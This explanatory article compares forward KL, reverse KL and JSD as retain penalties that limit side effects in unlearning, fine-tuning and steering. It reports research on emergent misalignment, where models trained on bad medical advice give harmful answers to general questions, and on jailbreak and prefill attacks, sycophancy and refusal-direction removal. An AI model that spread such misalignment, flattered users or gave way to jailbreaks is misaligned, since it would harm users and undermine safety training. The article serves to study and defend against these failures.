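The main argument for a bounded penalty, despite these drawbacks, is stability, but this argument is weaker for the retain term than it first appears. Forward KL can grow without limit, but the absolute values of its gradients with respect to the logits sum to at most 2, so a huge loss doesn't by itself cause a huge update. The argument is stronger against reverse KL, whose gradient can grow without limit when the model promotes a word that was extremely unlikely under the original model.

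A bounded penalty can also help when some retain prompts conflict with the forget set. For instance, if a model must forget the Challenger disaster, a retain text might mention the explosion. Forward KL keeps growing as the model forgets that text, whereas JSD soon levels off, so further forgetting adds little to the penalty. The bound also makes real damage hard to see in the average. In the example with 100 prompts, the ruined one raises the average JSD to only 0.006, so a developer who uses JSD also needs to check the highest values among the retain prompts.

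## Whose text the penalty is computed on

A language model predicts each token from the text before it, so a retain penalty has to compare two models' predictions on some particular text. The choice of text is separate from the direction of the KL, which determines how the penalty compares those predictions. Papers tend to pair forward KL with fixed text and reverse KL with text that the model writes during training, but developers can use either direction with either kind of text.

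### Sequence-level and token-level KL

Let P(y) and Q(y) be the probabilities that the original and intervened models give to a whole response y. Each is a product of next-token probabilities, so ln [P(y)/Q(y)] is a sum with one term per position. Averaging this sum over responses from the original model gives the first formula below. Swapping the two models gives the second.

KL(P‖Q) = Σₜ average of KL(pₜ‖qₜ) over the original model's text

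KL(Q‖P) = Σₜ average of KL(qₜ‖pₜ) over the intervened model's text

Here pₜ and qₜ are the two next-token distributions at position t, given the text so far. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar point out in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning* (2026) that crossed pairings, such as reverse KL on the original model's text, generally match neither sequence-level divergence. The formulas also require a sum over positions, so dividing each response's total by its length, as many training programs do, changes how much long responses count.

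Most retain penalties in unlearning use a fixed retain set. A "reverse KL" on such text is only a token-level quantity, because the text isn't sampled from the intervened model. Forward KL on human-written text isn't a sequence-level divergence either, but developers can easily make it one by sampling answers to the retain prompts from the original model. That model doesn't change during training, so they can sample the answers once and reuse them at every later step.

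### A failure that fixed text misses

Suppose a retain prompt asks where the town library is. A steering vector has raised the probability of one odd token from 0.01% to 1% at every position. After writing this token, the steered model starts repeating a phrase. At every later position, it gives the next word of the phrase a probability of 99%, while the original model would give that word 5%. All other words keep their relative probabilities.

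The steered model writes the odd token in 39% of 50-token responses, and the original model writes it in 0.5%. The table shows the KL summed over the 50 positions and averaged over responses.

| Source of the preceding text | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed retain text without the odd token | 0.47 | 1.81 |
| Original model | 0.98 | 2.16 |
| Steered model | 44.2 | 32.0 |

On the fixed text, forward and reverse KL both penalize the odd token's higher probability, but neither penalizes the repetition, because the text never reaches that point. Switching from forward to reverse KL makes the penalty about 4 times as large. Switching to the steered model's text makes forward KL 93 times as large and reverse KL 18 times as large.

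A low KL on sampled text doesn't guarantee that the text makes sense. If the text repeats a phrase, a real original model would also start to predict it after a few repetitions, and the KL at each position would fall even though the text was still useless. Piskorz and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to match an 8-billion-parameter teacher on the smaller model's own text. Between steps 10 and 20, the forward KL became small while both models' predictions were close to uniform over the vocabulary, because the cross-entropy and the teacher's entropy were both very large and almost cancelled.

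### Forgetting after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The best-known evidence about sampled text comes from models that learn a new task. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers from another source, whereas in reinforcement learning it writes its own answers and is rewarded for good ones. Two studies found that reinforcement learning preserves old abilities better than fine-tuning does. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, calls the opposite prediction the naive reading. That prediction is that fine-tuning should preserve old abilities because it minimizes a forward KL, which is mode-covering, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty should lose them because it minimizes a reverse KL, which is mode-seeking.

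In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used reinforcement learning and fine-tuning to teach Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct to do mathematics, answer chemistry questions or use software tools. They trained dozens of models with each method under different settings, without a KL penalty, and tested old abilities on six unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning left the old abilities almost unchanged, while fine-tuning caused substantial losses.

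*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on four Llama and Qwen models. The fine-tuning examples came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the two larger models. "Gain" is the increase on the new task and "drop" is the average decrease on the others, so a negative drop is an improvement.

| Model and new task | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: drop | Reinforcement learning: gain | Reinforcement learning: drop |
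|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

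The KL penalty doesn't explain the difference. Chen and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning without it, and the trade-off between gain and drop stayed about the same, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions.

Both teams concluded that the source of the text was what mattered. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions, varying whether the model trained on its own answers and whether it also learned from wrong ones. The model forgot less with the two methods that used its own answers, and learning from wrong answers made little difference.

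The text also has to be updated as the model changes during training. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct answers written by the original model, and the models still forgot a great deal. Forgetting was mild or absent when the model wrote new answers at the start of each epoch.

### Why mode-covering did not help

In fine-tuning, forward KL covers the modes of the new training data, which contains few or no examples of the old abilities. The loss therefore does not penalize forgetting them.

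Chen and colleagues illustrated the effect with two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. They trained each model until its overlap with the new curve had risen by 0.9. When the model was a single bell curve, its overlap with the old curve fell by 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL, as the naive reading predicts. When the model had two curves, the overlap fell by 0.12 under forward KL and very little under reverse KL, because training with reverse KL could move the spare curve to the new task. Even with two curves, reverse KL began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from both.

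Shenfeld and colleagues argue instead that the amount of change matters more than the method. They trained a small network to recognize clothing and to name any digit with the same parity as the one in a picture, so any even digit was correct for a 4. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Forward KL from the original network, measured on the digit task, predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96. Reverse KL had an R² of 0.93, and measures of weight change had at most 0.58. For the language models, forward KL had an R² of 0.71.

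If forgetting depends on the amount of change, fine-tuning should cause little forgetting when its examples stay close to the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the labels that would make every answer correct with the least KL from the original model. Fine-tuning on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. They used forward KL, but reverse KL would have given the same labels, because the only constraint is on the total probability of the correct answers.

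### Evidence against a simple rule

Piskorz and colleagues separated the factors that the two studies had varied together. They trained small models to match a larger teacher on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions, and varied the KL direction, the source of the text and the learning rate independently. The source of the text had little effect on forgetting. At the lower learning rate, average scores on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points in any configuration. At five times that rate, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points.

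The learning rate can't fully explain the earlier results, since Shenfeld and colleagues tried many rates and compared the best trade-offs from each method. The type of supervision may matter too. A teacher's full distribution gives the model many acceptable tokens at each position, whereas an example answer gives it only one. If so, a KL retain penalty may depend less on the source of its text than fine-tuning does, but no one has tested this on a retain penalty.

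The direction of the KL did affect learning. With forward KL, the small models reached an average accuracy of 71% to 73% on the new tasks in every configuration. With reverse KL, accuracy ranged from 35% to 72%, and at the lower learning rate it was much higher with the small model's own text. Piskorz and colleagues also proved that a small change in the source of the text changes the average forward-KL update by at most a proportionally small amount, provided the logits don't respond too sharply to the weights. Reverse KL has no such guarantee, because its gradient has no upper limit.

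The link between KL and forgetting is also weaker than an R² of 0.96 suggests. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 across their models, methods and tasks. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's internal circuits than fine-tuning did, and suggests that this may help explain forgetting where output KL doesn't. For models that control robots, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that preventing forgetting required a large pretrained model and updates restricted to a small set of added weights, as well as training on the model's own actions.

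### What carries over to retain penalties

These experiments concern learning new tasks, and most use no retain penalty, so they don't show which KL direction would work better in one. The models also trained on their own text to learn the task, whereas a retain penalty would be computed on such text to detect unwanted change. The results make it plausible that using text from the current model would help, but a direct test would change only the source of the retain text, keeping the target loss and KL direction fixed.

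The finding that KL on the new task predicts forgetting is hard to apply to unlearning, because a large KL on the forget set may mean only that the model has forgotten what it should. Developers therefore need to measure KL on prompts outside the forget set.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, give a more directly relevant result. They proved that

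loss of reward on an old task ≤ B √(H D / 2)

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum response length and D is the average forward KL per token. The bound requires prompts from the old task and text from the old model, so D is exactly a forward-KL retain penalty on the original model's text. By the same argument, reverse KL on the intervened model's text gives an equally strong bound. Fixed text from another source gives no such guarantee in either direction.

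The bound is loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and responses of 100 tokens, an average KL of 0.001 per token still allows the reward to fall by 0.22.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a KL penalty on the new task's prompts would preserve performance on old tasks. They trained vision-language models on five tasks in sequence. The penalty raised the 4-billion-parameter model's final average accuracy from 48.5% to 52.2%, but it did not improve accuracy consistently across three model sizes. Their own method, which limits changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, reached 67.3% on the same model.

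### Cost, variance and coverage

Fixed text takes the least compute, since the models can process all positions of a response at once. Using text from the intervened model means generating responses one token at a time and replacing them as the model changes. Chen and colleagues, working on fine-tuning, generated new responses once per epoch, which takes less compute than doing so at every step.

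Sampled text also makes the penalty noisier. A common shortcut estimates the KL from the probabilities of the sampled tokens alone. In the breakfast example, where "coffee" rose from 0.70 to 0.90 and "tea" fell from 0.25 to 0.05, the true reverse KL is 0.146. The estimate is 0.25 if the intervened model writes "coffee", −1.61 if it writes "tea" and 0 if it writes "milk". *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) recommends calculating the exact KL over the whole vocabulary at each position of the sampled text. The resulting estimate has the same average, is never negative and never has a higher variance. It requires no extra passes through the models, because they already produce all the probabilities.

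Computing the KL exactly at each position doesn't remove the randomness from sampling the texts. If one response in 1,000 falls into a loop, a sample of 100 responses has about a 90% chance of containing none. Most implementations also omit the extra term in the sequence-level gradient, which *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* restores. In the library example, a penalty without this term would discourage the repetition but would not penalize the odd token for starting it.

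The prompts determine which subjects the penalty covers, whichever model writes the text. A penalty on the intervened model's answers to questions about libraries can catch a loop in those answers, but it may miss damage to the model's medical advice. Fixed text takes less compute than sampled text, so the same computing budget can cover many more subjects. Developers without enough compute to train on sampled text can still periodically generate responses to varied prompts, measure the KL on them, and read some for problems that a low KL may hide.

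## Side effects measured in steering with a KL penalty

Most of the experiments so far changed a model's weights. Researchers have also used KL penalties to limit the side effects of changing its activations, and some measured the damage that remained. The researchers trained different things on different texts, and none compared forward and reverse KL. Their results are therefore better evidence that a KL penalty helps than that either direction works better.

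### ROME and "essence drift"

An early example comes from model editing, which replaces one fact in a model with another. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). In one example, ROME was used to make GPT-2 XL treat the physicist Pierre Curie as a medical researcher. ROME first finds a vector to add to one middle layer's activations at the last token of the name. It then changes one weight matrix so that the layer produces the new activations itself whenever the name appears.

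The loss for the vector has two main terms:

- The target loss makes "medicine" more likely after a prompt such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is", with various random texts in front of it.
- The retain penalty is the KL between the edited and original models' predictions for the prompt "Pierre Curie is a". The paper gives its weight, λ, as 100.

The penalty is meant to preserve the model's general understanding of who or what the subject is. Meng and colleagues call the loss of that understanding "essence drift".

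ROME's formula puts the edited model first, so the penalty is a reverse KL. The code computes the same direction, because it passes the original log-probabilities to PyTorch's `kl_div` as the first argument and the edited ones as the target. But it compares the predictions at the last token of the name, before "is a". Each GPT-2 prediction depends only on the tokens up to that point, so "is a" can't affect it. The penalty therefore covers only the prediction of the token right after "Pierre Curie", which might be "was" or a comma, and not the noun that would describe him.

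That may be one reason some drift remained. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, the model wrote that Microsoft had used the game for years "as a standard for Microsoft Office". Reverse KL heavily penalizes promoting unlikely words, so it would be well suited to preventing this kind of error if the penalty covered the right position.

In 7,500 test edits of GPT-2 XL, side effects on related subjects were small. After editing, the model preferred the true answer to the newly inserted one on 75.4% of questions about those subjects, down from 78.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact lowered the share to 40.4%. These scores are weak evidence about the KL term, because it covers only the edited subject. Most of the protection for other subjects comes from the last step, which chooses the weight change that least disturbs the layer's output on Wikipedia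 text.

### Training a model to tolerate steering

Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, approached the problem from the other side. Their method, KL-then-steer, leaves the steering vectors as they are and trains the model's weights so that steering changes little on ordinary prompts. Each training step on Llama-2-7B-chat works as follows:

1. Choose a concept such as crime or anger, and build a steering vector from 5 to 10 pairs of sentences that contrast it with harmless concepts such as tennis.
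2. Multiply the vector by a random positive or negative strength and add it to layers 2 to 22. In 12.5% of the steps, skip the steering.
3. Run this model, and the original model without steering, on a batch of conversations from UltraChat, a general chatbot dataset.
4. Update a small set of added weights to lower KL(steered‖original).

The formula is again a reverse KL, this time on fixed text, and it is the whole loss. The intended change comes later, when an engineer steers the trained model, so no target loss conflicts with the KL during training. The KL direction could therefore matter only if the added weights can't fully cancel the steering or if training ends too early.

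Stickland and colleagues found that steering still worked on jailbreak prompts, so the model did not ignore it on every prompt. They attribute this to the difference between those prompts and the UltraChat conversations. The table shows the results for a vector meant to make the model refuse harmful requests more reliably. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the start of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 rates the quality of ordinary conversations on a ten-point scale.

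| Model | Steering strength | Jailbreak success | Prefill attack success | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Original | 0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Original | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| After KL training | 0 | 20.4% | 90% | 6.63 |
| After KL training | 0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| After KL training | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |

At a steering strength of 0.5, the original model's MT-Bench score fell by 0.48 points and the trained model's by 0.20. At 0.75, both scores fell by more than a point, so the training reduced the side effects of strong steering but was far from eliminating them.

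The size of the benefit depends on which intended effect is held constant. Reducing jailbreak success to about 17.6% took a steering strength of 0.75 on the original model, which scored 4.67, but only 0.5 on the trained model, which scored 6.43. Reducing prefill attack success to 74% took a strength of 0.75 on both models, and the trained model's advantage shrank to half a point.

The benefit carried over to a behaviour that wasn't used in training. Stickland and colleagues steered the same two models away from sycophancy, defined here as choosing whichever answer the user suggests. At a strength of 1, the original model's rate of choosing the suggested answer fell from 71% to 41%, and the trained model's fell from 68% to 35%. The original model scored 6.45 on MT-Bench and the trained model scored 6.61. On questions without a suggestion, the original model's accuracy was 37% and the trained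 model's was 44%. Part of that gap existed before steering, when their accuracies were 35% and 38%. A perfect retain penalty would have kept the trained model's unsteered accuracy at 35%, so the training itself may have had a small, beneficial side effect.

### Ablations and alternatives to KL-then-steer

Stickland and colleagues used MT-Bench scores without steering to test whether training should sometimes skip the steering and which concepts to use. With the standard concepts, which had jailbroken the model in early tests, the score was 6.63 when training skipped the steering in 12.5% of steps and 6.44 when it never did. With a broader set of concepts, the scores were 6.49 and 6.44. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so differences of this size may be noise.

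In early experiments, the KL loss worked better than supervised fine-tuning on the original model's outputs. This came close to comparing reverse KL with forward KL, because cross-entropy on the original model's text is a noisy version of forward KL. But the noise, rather than the direction, may explain the result, and the paper gives no scores for it.

A simpler way to protect ordinary prompts is to leave them unsteered. Stickland and colleagues used a separate safety model, Llama Guard 2, to classify each prompt, and steered only on those it flagged as unsafe. It classified every MT-Bench question as safe, so the original model kept its full score of 6.53 with a steering strength of 0.5. But the classifier missed some harmful prompts, so steering reduced jailbreak success only to 20.0%. Combining the classifier with the KL-trained model gave a jailbreak success rate of 19.2% and an MT-Bench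 score of 6.63.

Conventional safety fine-tuning without steering lowered jailbreak success to 14.3% at an MT-Bench score of 6.43, a better result than KL-then-steer achieved alone. Stickland and colleagues conclude that steering is a useful addition to such fine-tuning but not a replacement for it.

### A learned direction with a forward-KL retain term

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, put the KL in the training loss of the direction itself and left the weights frozen. They studied directions in the activations that are linked to refusals. Instead of adding a vector, their main intervention removes the part of the activations h that lies along a direction r of length 1:

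h − r (r·h)

Researchers usually find such a direction by subtracting one average activation from another, as for a steering vector. Wollschläger and colleagues instead start from a random direction and improve it by gradient descent. Their loss includes a retain term that compares the model's predictions on harmless instructions with and without the intervention. The instructions come from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday requests.

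The retain text is the first 29 tokens of the original model's answer to each instruction. The penalty is the KL averaged over those 29 token positions and the next one. The formula puts the original model first, so it is a forward KL, although the paper's pseudocode lists the two models in the opposite order. Because the original model generates the text, the penalty is close to a sequence-level forward KL for the start of each answer, divided by the number of tokens.

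The clearest side effect was on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The table compares the averaged direction with the learned one.

| Model | Original score | Points lost, averaged direction | Points lost, learned direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
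| Qwen2.5 3B | 57.2 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.1 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70.8 | 7.5 | 2.9 |

The learned direction did less damage on every model, and the average loss fell from 5.6 points to 3.1. Some loss remained, perhaps because everyday instructions rarely resemble questions about misconceptions.

On three other benchmarks, covering general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics, neither direction changed any model's score by more than 3 points. The learned direction usually kept scores closer to the original, but not always. It raised Llama 3 8B's mathematics score from 63.5 to 66.2, an improvement that should still count as a change under a retain penalty. On Qwen2.5 3B, it lowered scores more than the averaged direction did in both science (1.2 points against 0.1) and mathematics (1.7 against 0.9).

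Learned and averaged directions differ in more than the retain term, so the table alone can't show that the KL penalty caused the difference in their results. Both also went through the same selection procedure, which rejects candidates whose KL on harmless instructions is too high, so the averaged directions had some protection too. On Qwen2.5 7B, only one averaged direction passed.

A sweep of the retain weight λ gives better evidence. Wollschläger and colleagues trained directions for Qwen2.5 3B with different values of λ and the same target losses, then measured the average change over the four benchmarks. As λ rose to 4, the side effects shrank and the intended effect weakened only slightly. Above 4, the intended effect dropped sharply. Several values of λ gave smaller side effects and a stronger intended effect than the averaged direction. Since only λ changed, the forward KL penalty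 caused the reduction in side effects. The sweep doesn't include reverse KL or JSD, so it can't show whether either would do better.

### Keeping bad medical advice from spreading

The largest gap between a KL penalty and ordinary retain data appears in experiments on emergent misalignment, in which a model learns harmful behaviour from examples in one narrow domain and then behaves harmfully in unrelated ones. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, trained a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. To find out why the behaviour spreads, they tried to produce a model that gave bad advice only about medicine.

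They first mixed the bad medical advice with good advice in other domains. Training on this mixture applies a cross-entropy loss to the retain data, weighted by the mixing proportions instead of λ. The misalignment still spread when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. With less bad advice than that, the model failed to learn the medical behaviour properly.

A KL penalty worked much better. For each medical example, GPT-4o wrote a parallel question in another domain, such as finance, with one correct and one incorrect answer. Training jointly minimized the cross-entropy on the bad medical advice and the KL between the trained and original models on a mixture of those correct and incorrect answers.

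| Training | Bad advice on medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | about 60% | about 40% |
| Diluted 1:12 with good advice in other domains | under 5% | 0% |
| KL penalty in other domains | up to 65% | 0% |

Turner and colleagues found that the KL method worked for a single steering vector added at layer 24 of the model's 48, and for two sizes of added weights at the same layer. They describe the penalty only as the KL "between" the two models, so the result can't be used as evidence for either forward or reverse KL.

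Part of the KL penalty's advantage may come from the text it was computed on. That text included incorrect answers in other domains, so the penalty covered what the model should predict once a bad answer has begun. The mixture contained only good answers in those domains. Training on the incorrect answers with cross-entropy would have taught the model to repeat them, but a KL penalty can use them safely because it only penalizes changes from the model's original predictions. Separating the effect of the loss from that of the text would require computing the KL penalty on the good answers alone.

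The weights also differed greatly. The best λ for the steering vector was one million, but how strong a penalty that is depends on how the code averages the KL. With PyTorch's default setting and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, it would equal a weight of about 7 on the average KL per position.

### Hidden and returning side effects

A penalty can hide a side effect without removing its cause. With smaller values of λ, some of the models gave no misaligned answers to general questions until Turner and colleagues scaled up the trained weights. With larger values, scaling up the weights did not produce misaligned answers. An engineer who trains a steering vector with a KL penalty should therefore test it at higher strengths than the one used in training.

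When the penalty was removed and training continued on the medical examples alone, both the steering vector and the added weights drifted back to general misalignment. Adding the penalty to a model that was already generally misaligned eventually confined the bad advice to medicine. The KL penalty could therefore reverse general misalignment as well as prevent it, at least for errors of this size.

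The drift back suggests that the target loss itself favours the side effect. Turner and colleagues confirmed that the generally misaligned versions had a lower loss on the medical examples than the narrow ones, and usually reached their best loss with smaller weights or a shorter vector. In the discussion under the post, one of the researchers suggested, without having tested it yet, that this is because a narrow model has to distinguish medical questions from others, and cross-entropy heavily penalises confident mistakes.

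For example, a model that gives the bad answer a probability of 90% on every question has a loss of 0.11. A model that misclassifies 8% of the questions as non-medical, and gives the bad answer a probability of 1% on those and 99% on the rest, has a slightly higher average probability but a loss of 0.38. The retain penalty has to outweigh this difference throughout training.

### The same penalty on the training text

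Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, also used a KL penalty against emergent misalignment, but computed it on the harmful training examples. They fine-tuned added weights in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on bad code or bad legal, medical or security advice. Their work shows what happens when a retain penalty covers the text on which the model is supposed to change, though it used fine-tuning rather than steering.

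For comparison, they mixed in ordinary conversations equal to 5% of the training data. The answers came from an existing dataset in one version and from the original model in another. A third version used a selection of the dataset's examples to which misaligned models assigned especially low probability compared with the aligned model. The table averages the results over the four domains.

| Training | Misaligned answers, general questions | Incoherent answers, general questions | Harmful answers in the trained domain |
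|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL on the training examples | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Random conversations | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Original model's own answers | 1.9% | 14.5% | 36.6% |
| Selected conversations | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

General answers were by far the most coherent with the KL penalty, but the penalty also cut the intended behaviour by nearly half. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, which applied the KL penalty only to non-medical domains, the model learned the medical behaviour as well as it did without a penalty.

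The side effect is clearest on a harmless task that contradicts what the model already knows. Kaczér and colleagues trained models to simplify algebra with swapped meanings for the arithmetic symbols. On the three versions with swapped symbols, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, while accuracy with the KL penalty stayed at 0% or 1%. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language the model had probably seen little of, and the score rose from 41.6% to 44.6%.

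The coherence scores weakly support using the original model's own answers. Using them left 14.5% of general responses incoherent, compared with 18.5% for the dataset's answers. However, each score comes from a single run, and selecting conversations from the dataset worked at least as well. As with KL-then-steer, cross-entropy on the original model's answers amounts to a noisy forward KL.

Kaczér and colleagues conclude that mixing in carefully selected conversations is the best defence overall, whereas the results of Turner and colleagues favour a KL penalty. These conclusions are compatible because the two groups applied the penalty differently. Kaczér and colleagues applied it to the training examples with λ set to 0.1, and there it directly opposed the target loss, while Turner and colleagues applied it to text where it conflicted much less with that loss. Neither group reports the direction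 of its KL.

### What prevents a direct comparison

A search found no study that trains the same steering vector under both KL directions, JSD and cross-entropy, though one may exist. Comparing existing experiments can't substitute for such a study, because they differ in KL direction and in almost everything else.

| Experiment | What training changes | KL direction | Text for the KL | Main measures of side effects |
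|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | A vector, later written into the weights | Reverse | The edited subject's name | Related facts, fluency |
| Stickland and colleagues | Added weights | Reverse | Chatbot conversations | Conversation quality, TruthfulQA |
| Wollschläger and colleagues | A direction to remove | Forward | The original model's answers to harmless prompts | TruthfulQA and three other benchmarks |
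| Turner and colleagues | A vector or added weights | Not stated | Good and bad advice outside medicine | Misaligned answers |
| Kaczér and colleagues | Added weights | Not stated | The harmful training examples | Misaligned and incoherent answers |

Comparing forward and reverse KL by the TruthfulQA scores in these two experiments would be misleading, because the difference could come entirely from the target behaviour. The model that Stickland and colleagues steered with reverse KL scored higher than the original model, while all seven models that Wollschläger and colleagues tested with forward KL scored lower. But Stickland and colleagues used a vector that pushed the model away from sycophancy, which could well make its answers more accurate, whereas Wollschläger and colleagues removed a direction linked to refusals.

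The measures are also poorly suited to distinguishing the effects of forward KL from those of reverse KL. If forward KL does little to prevent absurd words and reverse KL does little to prevent the loss of alternatives, the side effects to look for are strange text with forward KL and a narrower range of answers with reverse KL. ROME's fluency score and the incoherence rates of Kaczér and colleagues can detect some strange text. None of the main measures in the table would show that a model had started giving the same answer every time, since that answer might be good. Detecting this requires sampling many answers to each prompt.

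Other work on steering comes close to the missing comparison but doesn't make it. Entesari and colleagues approximate a reverse KL, and Park and colleagues compare a path derived from forward KL with ordinary steering. *CANS* uses a second-order approximation that is the same for both directions of KL. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) analyses steering vectors under a forward KL, but uses it as the target loss, to pull the model towards a teacher. *OPIUM* (2026) optimizes a steering vector to limit side effects by matching activations in a later layer, so its penalty doesn't compare next-token distributions.

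The retain-weight sweep by Wollschläger and colleagues is a good template for comparing the penalties directly. An experimenter could choose a harmless target such as formality, fix the target loss, layer and retain prompts, and train a vector at many values of λ under each penalty. Plotting side effects against the strength of the intended effect would give one curve per penalty, so there would be no need to find equivalent values of λ. The test should include strong steering, because the two KL directions and a rescaled JSD are almost identical when predictions on the retain text barely change.
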